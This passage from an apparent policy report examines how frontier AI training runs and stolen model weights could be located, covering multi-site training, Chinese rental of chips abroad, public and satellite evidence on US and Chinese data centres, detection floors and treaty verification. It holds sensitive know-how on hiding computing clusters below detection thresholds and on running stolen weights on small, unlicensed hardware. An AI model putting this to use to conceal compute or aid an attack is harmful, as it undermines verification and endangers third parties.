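Renting increases the number of buildings where a training run could be taking place. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. It warns against assuming that either developer uses all of its suppliers' computing capacity. An attacker who knew only that OpenAI had started an important run would have to consider the sites of at least three companies, most of which also have other customers. The companies announce some of their largest deals, but not which job runs in which data hall.

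A run can also stop in one place and resume in another from a checkpoint. A checkpoint is larger than the finished model because the training software keeps extra numbers for each weight. A common setup needs about 14 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, would be about 9.4 terabytes. A link of 5 gigabits per second could copy that in a little over four hours. A cautious developer would already keep a copy elsewhere.

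Finding enough free chips at the second site would be harder. But Denain and Wu found that final runs took only a minority of research computing, so a developer that lost a site could pause experiments and use those chips for the run. There seems to be no public example of a developer moving a frontier run between sites in this way, so it is uncertain how long the move would take.

### One run on several sites

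The chips in an ordinary run exchange results after every step, so a slow connection between two sites would leave both waiting. The amount of data is a bigger problem than distance, since the sites have to exchange a number for every weight in the model. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Light in a glass fiber covers that distance in about 6 milliseconds, a tiny part of a training step.

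Microsoft's solution is a very fast network. The company says it laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". He is describing the system's purpose, and *Infinite scale* does not name any model that Microsoft or a customer trained across both sites.

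Google said in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest one, Gemini Ultra, across several data centers, but it did not say how far apart they were. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of how such training affects AI governance, also reports that several AI developers already train across data centers.

A second approach is to exchange less data. Google's method is called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each group of chips, which may be a whole data center, gets a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. It trains alone for a fixed number of steps, 24 in Google's latest experiments, and only then reports how far its weights have moved. A coordinating program averages the changes:

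Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ<sub>shared</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

Here M is the number of groups, θ<sub>shared</sub> is the set of weights they all started from, and θ<sub>m</sub> is the set that group m ended with. The program uses Δ to update the shared weights and sends the result back to every group. A later version sends the weights one small piece per step to avoid bursts of traffic.

The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also removes the waiting, because the coordinator goes ahead with whichever groups have reported. A group that drops out can copy the current state from another group when it returns. The table combines results from the technical paper and from Google's announcement of the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

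| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centers (simulated) | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second |
| Useful work with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures (simulated) | 58 percent | 88 percent |
| Average benchmark score | 64.4 percent | 64.1 percent |
| Training time with four times the chips for half the computation | 0.80 of normal | 0.62 of normal |

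The 58 percent figure is for conventional training that can continue with fewer chips when some fail. Without that ability, the figure falls to 27 percent. The researchers also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run without losing quality, so a developer could add older clusters instead of looking for a matching set.

Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard considers achievable with existing links between data centers. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods.

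These experiments were small by frontier standards. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), the paper's most demanding run took about 3 × 10^22 operations (6 × 5 billion weights × 1 trillion tokens). A recent frontier run takes more than 3,000 times as many. The researchers found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but that trend may not continue over such a large gap. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described the work as research. A developer that had trained a frontier model this way might not announce it.

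Startups have relied even less on data centers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* notes that Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with billions of weights this way. It also calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 over home internet connections would take 5,000 years if the computers exchanged everything after every step.

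China has its own projects for joining distant computing centers. In December 2025, Chinese media reported the launch of a research network linking about 40 cities. The network's engineers claimed that the connected centers could work at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center. That would be impressive for a frontier run, but the figure means little without the size of the model and the number of chips at each end.

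Spreading a run across sites would change what an attack could achieve. With conventional training, losing one of two sites would stop the run until engineers restarted it from a checkpoint. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other site would carry on more slowly, as training did when Google's researchers deliberately removed whole groups of chips.

### Single sites are still large enough

Developers with access to the biggest sites have had little need to spread out their runs because those sites have grown so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. At Lee's rate of 23 such runs a month, Microsoft's Atlanta site, as it stood in December 2025, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a week if it did nothing else. A run ten times larger would take a little over two months. Colossus 2 has since become much bigger than the Atlanta site was then.

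The argument therefore still holds for capacity, but it doesn't show that developers keep each run at one site. They may spread a run out because their available chips are at different sites, or because no single landlord will rent them a whole site.

Power needs could eventually force developers to spread training runs across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, about four times the IT power of Colossus 2. Microsoft already says that large jobs are outgrowing single facilities, although it has a commercial interest in promoting its network. Epoch AI expects training times to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, after which developers may use more chips per run, possibly in several clusters.

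Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that it is technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites, each next to an existing gas power plant and connected by a total of 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would average about 435 megawatts, and satellites can easily see data centers of that size. Dispersal on this scale would therefore not hide the run, though it would give an attacker many more buildings to target.

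Spreading a training run across sites would not hide the developer either. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own enough computing for a frontier model, even counting all their locations together. This is reassuring for a regulator, who can write to the company, but an attacker would still have to work out which of the company's sites were taking part.

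### Chinese training outside China

A Chinese company's training run may take place outside China. American export controls have kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but until November 2026 they could generally rent the same chips abroad. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used leased data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia to train their latest language models.

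Some of these deals are large. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). That is about 17 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and they are newer. On paper, Aolani Cloud would own and operate the Malaysian cluster, but it had only about $100 million worth of hardware before the $2.5 billion project, and it was unclear who was paying. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider. It also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

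Chinese companies have also rented chips inside the United States. The Information, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement, reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips there from Oracle. Elsewhere, the company renting out the chips may also be Chinese. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

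The total is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 through 2025, subtracted chips sold to China or to companies that don't run clouds, subtracted what American AI developers use, and made further adjustments. The result is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented, not really an estimate of what they did rent. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists had reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it.

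At the low end, Chinese companies would have been renting about as much computing as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into the country. King cites a ChinaTalk simulation that put rented computing somewhat higher, at about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also estimated China's total computing from what Chinese models would need, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That nearly matched its separate count of supply, but the analyst admitted to a good deal of guesswork and warned that both figures could be wrong. An attacker couldn't locate a particular run from any of these totals. Cloud companies might know where it was, but King writes that if they track how much Chinese customers rent, they don't publish the figures or, as far as King knows, share them with the US government.

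The Kimi K3 affair suggests that Washington had no complete picture of where Chinese companies were using chips abroad. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, with results almost as good as those of the latest American systems. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, export-control officials began compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies rent chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Intelligence agencies may have known more, but the export-control officials started their list only after the model was finished.

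A new American rule may make such training easier to trace. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to provide advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few for a frontier run. The limit applies to "linked data centers" together, so operators can't get around it by dividing a customer's work among connected sites.

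The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. License applications could therefore give the US government a record connecting a Chinese developer to a particular site, which satellite images can't provide.

The rule's effect is still uncertain. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) reported a rush for capacity shortly before the rule appeared. Stanciuc had noted in August that it was unclear whether the bureau could regulate cloud services, since its powers concern the movement of goods. If the rule works, some training may move back to China, where American officials would see less of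 it.

When a Chinese company rents computing abroad, an American search confined to Chinese territory would miss the training run, and an attack could hit a third country. A strike on ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia would destroy a Malaysian operator's property in a country that had no part in the dispute. Tencent's rented chips belong to a company in Japan, an American ally. If the run were on Oracle's machines in the United States, Washington could order Oracle to cut off the customer and would have no reason to attack.

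China has much less of this leverage. According to King, American cloud companies account for about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing, and Beijing can't order them to switch off a customer.

### Finding a stolen model

Finding a stolen model would be harder than finding a training run, because a thief needs only the finished weights and enough chips to run them. DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of its V3 model. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. At two bytes each, a format many developers use, they would take up about 1.3 terabytes.

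The chips that run the model must hold its weights in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the one-byte version needs at least nine chips. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so two servers would be enough, with some room left for the model's working data. DeepSeek used 128 times as many chips for training as the 16 in these two servers. The two servers would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly a thirtieth of the capacity of the smallest data centers that Clymer's satellite classifier missed.

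Frontier models may be several times larger than V3. A model with 5 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes at one byte each and need 63 H100s, or eight servers with 64 chips in total. These would fit in a few racks in an ordinary building. A thief could also rent the chips, and 64 H100s are less than a tenth of the number that would require a license under the November rule.

These are the requirements for running the model at all. A group that wanted to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at once, as in the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, would need many more chips. Assuming, only for illustration, that each pair of servers could run 50 copies of a V3-sized model at once, the group would need 3,200 chips and about 3 megawatts. If each set of eight servers could run 50 copies of the 5-trillion-weight model, it would need 12,800 chips and about 13 megawatts,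 enough for a satellite search to have some chance of finding the building. The most dangerous use of a stolen model might therefore also be the easiest to detect, but only after the thief had assembled the chips.

The best chance of tracing a stolen model is probably at the moment of the theft, when the developer's network records might show where the first copy went. After that, anyone with a copy can make more without leaving any trace in the developer's records. A government that found and destroyed one set of servers could not tell whether someone had another copy stored offline.

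## How visible American and Chinese sites are to each other

The United States and China are the countries most likely to look for each other's training runs, but they have unequal access to information about each other's sites. A company that builds a large data center in the United States has to file paperwork with several public bodies, many of which post it online. Chinese builders file paperwork too, but foreigners have more trouble obtaining it. AI Frontiers suggests that "the Chinese might have the easier task", mainly because American developers have lax security and work in an open society. This is probably right for buildings, but much less clear for the models that developers train inside them.

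### Stargate Abilene from public records

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight data center buildings, and an outsider could have followed almost every stage of the project from a desk. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* draws on these sources, among others:

- an application for an air quality permit, with blueprints of the first two buildings
- a filing with a Texas regulator that gives the expected completion date of the second building's data halls
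- a report by Crusoe, the company that built the campus
- a contractor's description of the substations
- Oracle's public statements, including remarks to its investors
- drone images, and satellite images that go back to the first land clearing in May 2024.

Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and based several of them on documents like these. Crusoe had put IT power alone at 103 megawatts per building. In September 2026 Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the customer had received six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, which is exactly six times 103. Oracle may have been repeating Crusoe's number, but it had a legal reason to be careful about what it told investors.

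By November 1, Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were running, with 824 megawatts of IT power and just over a million H100-equivalents. It listed Oracle as the chips' owner and OpenAI as their user. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, so a quarter of the total is inferred from how long the earlier ones took.

A similar inference had gone wrong in the spring. On April 17, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were probably operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. The third and fourth had looked complete in a satellite image from March, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI had therefore overestimated the site's computing capacity by about a factor of two, and it discovered the error because Oracle published the power figure.

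Abilene is unusually well documented, but American data centers leave other traces too. Epoch AI has also used a tax agreement between a developer and a local government, and a list of large new electricity customers from MISO, a regional grid operator. Google publishes a directory of its own data centers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that several organizations, including a national laboratory, compile such information into maps, but that no single public database is complete. 404 Media points out that state and local rules differ, so some construction records stay private.

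Even good American records go out of date. OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts of total power, but it moved the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took a 900-megawatt site next door. An observer who relied on the earlier plans would have attributed Microsoft's buildings to OpenAI. Outsiders know who the tenant at Abilene is, but no permit or earnings call shows which jobs it runs there.

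### What foreigners can find out in China

Chinese governments at every level publish a great deal, but much of it doesn't load abroad. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official government websites in China from 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible. About 10 percent of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors, while most of the other failures came from slow or fragmented networks. In 2022 and 2023 foreigners also lost access to several private services, including Qichacha, a database of company records that an investigator would use to find out who owns a data center.

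Chinese officials have been open about one motive. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for measures to stop state secrets leaking through "data aggregation", which means piecing together a secret from documents that are harmless on their own. Epoch AI's work on Abilene is an example of the technique. The United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of government and military websites.

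These barriers probably hinder academics and journalists much more than intelligence agencies, which can presumably arrange a connection inside China. Deleted documents are a bigger problem for an agency, unless it saved copies in time. Brussee reports that more Chinese government data is being deleted than before.

Chinese companies also disclose less than American ones. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. ByteDance and several of its largest landlords are unlisted, so they don't file the annual reports that American stock-market rules require. The only two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026.

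Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks chips and data centers, counted more than 1,000 facilities in China, run by over 60 operators, with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity. They put US capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Earlier published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15, so even the industry's total size was uncertain.

SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its count of 1,000 facilities. Customers can see the tenants of individual buildings, but other readers can't check the total. The count covers data centers of all kinds and doesn't yet show AI capacity, which SemiAnalysis plans to add later. An intelligence agency could buy the data but would still have to work out which facilities mattered for AI training.

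Chinese local governments and companies, however, like to boast about their sites. In August 2026 state media celebrated the opening of the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) called it China's largest AI computing park and gave its planned capacity as 2 gigawatts. The owner, Envision, let foreign analysts tour the campus in September. In *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) reported that one phase of 120 megawatts was finished and the rest was still under construction. They put the planned IT capacity at up to 800 megawatts. The two planned totals may cover different things, but anyone who took the opening announcement to mean that the whole campus was running would have overestimated its working capacity many times over.

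The analysts also cite a local report of 22 data center projects in the surrounding industrial zone, with nearly 30,000 construction workers. In November, CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) included pictures of construction in Ulanqab and interviews with local farmers. The buildings were not hidden, but Tan and colleagues describe the tenants only as "two internet giants".

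Official documents can also reveal plans that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, Bloomberg reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to uncover plans for dozens of data centers in Xinjiang that were to hold nearly 115,000 Nvidia chips. American rules barred China from buying the chips, and US officials doubted that it could obtain so many. The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they don't show that any chips arrived.

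### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed public study of a Chinese AI site, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, came out on November 12, 2026. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They had commercial satellite images, Huawei's documents, a local government notice and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales, but nothing comparable to Oracle's statement to investors.

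The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. They found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment in the other two zones, and estimated from the cooling units that these buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

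Epoch AI's directory gives the same campus only 170 megawatts. Two adjustments account for the difference:

| IT power | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 286 megawatts | Four finished buildings, if every rack were full |
| 216 megawatts | The same four buildings with about 76 percent of racks in use |
| 170 megawatts | The three buildings already operating, also at 76 percent |
| 351 megawatts | A projection for early 2028, with a fifth building |

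The fourth building had shown no sign of operation. The local government announced in September that the building had passed a completion step, and Epoch AI assumed Huawei would need three more months to install the servers.

The 76 percent occupancy rate is a reported average for the whole Horinger development area, which contains more than Huawei's campus. A satellite image can't show how many racks are filled in Huawei's three working buildings. If every rack were full, the buildings would have about 224 megawatts of IT power instead of 170, and nearly a third more computing.

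Cottier and Bye inferred which chips each building contained from what Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated a total of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI had just cut its estimate for Wuhu by almost half, which suggests the wide interval is justified.

Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 later that month, which lowers the share to between 5 and 6 percent. Horinger is still probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. After a broad search of the country's main hubs, Epoch AI thought only two other sites were likely to match or slightly exceed it. One was Wuhu, but the central estimate for Wuhu had just fallen well below Horinger's,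 so the order of the top few sites is uncertain.

The study could not establish who uses the chips. Huawei's documents describe servers built mainly for training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye infer that the campus "likely serves a diverse set of end users". Epoch AI's directory names Huawei as the owner of the chips but lists no user. An American official could not tell from the study whether a particular Chinese developer was training its next model at Horinger, while a Chinese official looking at Abilene would at least know that OpenAI was the tenant.

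### Commercial satellites and a rumor about Beijing

Both countries can photograph each other's sites, and anyone can buy satellite images of them. In June 2026 a Chinese company, Changguang Satellite, posted detailed images of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California, according to *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026). The US government had already sanctioned the company for allegedly helping Iran. A spokesman called the release "routine satellite news" and said the images were publicly available.

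The release of overhead pictures of American technology sites shows only that a Chinese company sells them. The pictures are of office buildings rather than data centers, and the location of Apple's headquarters was already well known. China's government surely had such pictures already. Commercial imagery matters more to journalists, researchers and smaller states, which can now check some of what the United States and China claim about each other.

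Pictures have not ended speculation about secret sites. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, suggests that a military complex of about 1,500 acres under construction in southwest Beijing could conceal a data center for developing human-level AI. The *Financial Times* has reported signs of underground construction at the complex. But Webster writes that there is "no public evidence" of large-scale AI computing there, and calls the underlying review preliminary and non-specialist.

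The theory rests on the complex's size, security and room to expand, which one would expect of any large military headquarters. Webster adds that China would conceal the evidence if such a program existed. That is true, but then a lack of evidence can't count against the theory, and one could make the same argument about almost any closed site in either country. An attacker would need positive evidence, such as chips traced to the complex.

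### Who sees more

There is a strong case that China has the better view of commercial buildings. A Chinese analyst can learn the location, size, power supply, chip owner and tenant of a site like Abilene from documents in English. An American analyst looking at Horinger gets a rougher estimate of its size and cannot identify the tenant. People are also easier to approach in the United States. Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, told Congress that staff at American AI developers travel, change jobs and publish research, which creates a "massive attack surface".

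American analysts, however, have the advantage in studying finished models. Most Chinese developers publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models, so foreigners can study these models only by sending them questions, and can't do that until the models are released. A Chinese analyst could therefore know every building at Abilene and still have little idea what OpenAI's next model can do.

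American analysts shouldn't assume that the published Chinese models are China's best. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said it was "quite possible" that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). He cited no example, but a developer would be least likely to publish the result of a decisive run.

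China's shortage of chips should also make its large clusters easier to notice. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger alone accounts for about 11 percent of them. A secret second cluster of that size would leave a substantial share of the supply unaccounted for. A cluster of the same size in the United States, about 81,000 H100-equivalents, would be much harder to notice, since Abilene alone has more than 12 times as many.

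This helps only someone who can see where the chips go. Nobody outside Huawei seems to have counted deliveries to Horinger, and the 11 percent comes from Epoch AI's estimates of cooling, occupancy and sales. Huawei's sales figures also exclude smuggled Nvidia chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

News of big Chinese projects tends to get out early. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (September 2026) cited people familiar with a data center that DeepSeek was still building, where it planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, 78 times the number of chips it had used to train V3. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Horinger has now.

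An American agency that read the report would have had a developer, a region, a chip type and a rough size before the site opened, which is more than the satellite study established about the users of Horinger. But the report came from anonymous sources and described a plan. How much warning such a report gives depends on how fast the site is built. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, but Epoch AI found that Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation.

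## Models of how large a hidden cluster could be

News reports and tenders reveal projects that someone was willing to disclose. Researchers have had to rely on theory to estimate how much computing a state could hide if nobody disclosed it. Nearly all of them were studying whether a treaty could work, so they assume inspectors, declared sites or controls on new chips.

### How detection fails as a site shrinks

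Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the detection floor, the size below which a method no longer reliably distinguishes an AI data center from other buildings. They compare sites of several sizes and ask whether the cooling equipment and power draw would still look unusual.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Yes, and it would be difficult to hide |
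| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually, because the equipment is too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

Cooling stops being distinctive below about 5 to 10 megawatts, because the largest equipment makes economic sense only above that size and operators of smaller sites buy the same products as everyone else. At 100 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. An aircraft can photograph details a few centimeters across, but its pictures would still show an ordinary chiller. Power records wouldn't distinguish the cluster either, since millions of American businesses could plausibly have a steady load of 100 kilowatts.

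Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners made no effort to hide them. They cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents whose owners did try to hide them. The only upper limit they offer is the number of chips with no known owner.

The floor of 10,000 is based only on the test of Clymer's classifier, and that test doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable. The range for concealed sites has even less evidence behind it, because nobody has published a test on a site whose owner was trying to hide it.

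The floor is close to the size of the smallest cluster that could complete a recent frontier run. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, then 10,000 of them would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10^26 operations. That is slightly longer than Epoch AI's nine-month limit. A cluster of 100,000 would need about a month, and one of 1,000 almost eight years. A single site well below the floor would therefore take too long to train a frontier model at today's scale. An attacker would care most about sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, the range where the estimate is least certain.

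### The underwater case

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines an extreme form of concealment, a training run on a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, while a partly submerged data center off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

The researchers think existing technology could deliver the power and remove the heat. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many common faults need someone to unplug a part or clean a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a great deal of spare equipment instead, but that would be expensive and slow.

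Such a project would be easiest to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables this cluster would need. The capsules would probably come from a small number of known shipyards. Satellites can monitor both the ships and the shipyards.

Once the cluster was running, most of these signs would disappear. In most open coastal waters, the heat would change the surface temperature by less than its natural variation. Transformers would give off a steady hum, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same tone. Repair ships might reveal the site later, but an observer who started looking after the cables were in place would have missed the best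 opportunity to find it. An attacker who became worried only when a rival's models improved could easily start that late.

The researchers think it would be much easier to hide computing in a data center that looks like an ordinary industrial building, because its construction, deliveries and staff would attract less attention. They accept that such a building might be easier to detect once it was operating. The comparison is plausible, but it gets only one paragraph in a study about the sea. The researchers do not calculate how noticeable 150 megawatts of heat would be on land, where cooling equipment is the main clue.

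### How long a rival has to respond

A hidden site can serve its purpose even if it is eventually found, as long as the discovery comes too late for the rival to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this deadline for a case in which two countries agree to stop improving their AI and one secretly continues. The response window is the time the other country has to act. If the country that is behind cheats, the window is the time the cheater needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program.

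In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is the monthly progress from its own research.

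The window shrinks during the pause, even if both sides comply and the gap stays the same, because both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

| Start of the secret advance | Main example | Six months behind, with equal computing | Equal in capability and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
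| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 4.4 months | 12.0 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 2.4 months | 7.0 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.2 months | 3.9 months |

Nearly equal rivals have less time for two reasons. A follower with as many chips as the leader can rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. And if the two are already equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. The last column therefore shows the time a cheater needs to build a decisive lead rather than to catch up, assuming this takes 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. If six months' progress were enough, the window would be half as long from the beginning. China seems closer to the United States in published models than in chips, so the main example probably fits the two countries better than the columns with equal computing.

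Gan then asks how good monitoring must be to deter cheating. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, undetected cheating is worth 3.2, and a renewed race after the cheater is caught is worth 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance p of escaping detection satisfies

3.2p + 1.0(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which means that p can be as high as 68 percent. Monitoring has to catch a cheater within the window only 32 percent of the time. But a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32 percent, and at some point it costs more than cooperation is worth. With the costs in the example, this happens when the window falls below 6.89 months, which is 18.9 months into the pause. An agreement between countries equal in both capability and computing could last only 12.4 months. With equal computing and a six-month gap, it could not start at all.

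A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a treaty partner that has a lot to lose, but it would be a poor basis for sabotage. By the same formula, an attacker who wanted to miss no more than 10 percent of secret advances would need six times as much monitoring. The model also assumes there are no false alarms.

The response in the model is also easier than an attack. The leader only has to restart its own research, which it can do without knowing where the cheater's chips are. An attacker would have to find the site first, which could delay the response. If the response takes two months to carry out, the agreement in the main example stops working after 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

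These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Halving that cost extends the main agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Overtaking the leader's frozen program would not necessarily be decisive either. In the main example, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts, even if it did nothing until a planned 36-month pause ended. The more robust result is that the time to respond gets shorter if chip stocks keep growing.

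### What works without consent

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whether they need the other side's consent. They classify five as not needing it, but other researchers disagree about some of them.

| Method | Usable without consent? |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes |
| Spies, intercepted messages and network intrusion | Yes |
| Customs and financial records | Only those that the state or its partners hold, or that it can steal |
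| Whistleblowers | Partly, but regular private contact with staff needs cooperation |
| Electricity records | Only by espionage |
| Aircraft and sensors near the site | Only by covert entry |
| Inspections and formal staff interviews | No |
| Meters and network taps attached to chips | No |
| Reporting features built into chips | No, unless the chips' maker controls them |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to expose a violation even if the others fail. Three are technical (security features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence). They describe only national intelligence as possibly feasible unilaterally, and call its effectiveness unclear. They list satellite images among 15 supplementary methods that they consider too limited or too easy to evade to count as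 layers, though evading them may involve more people and so more possible informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, but the researchers expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken all three layers that rely on people.

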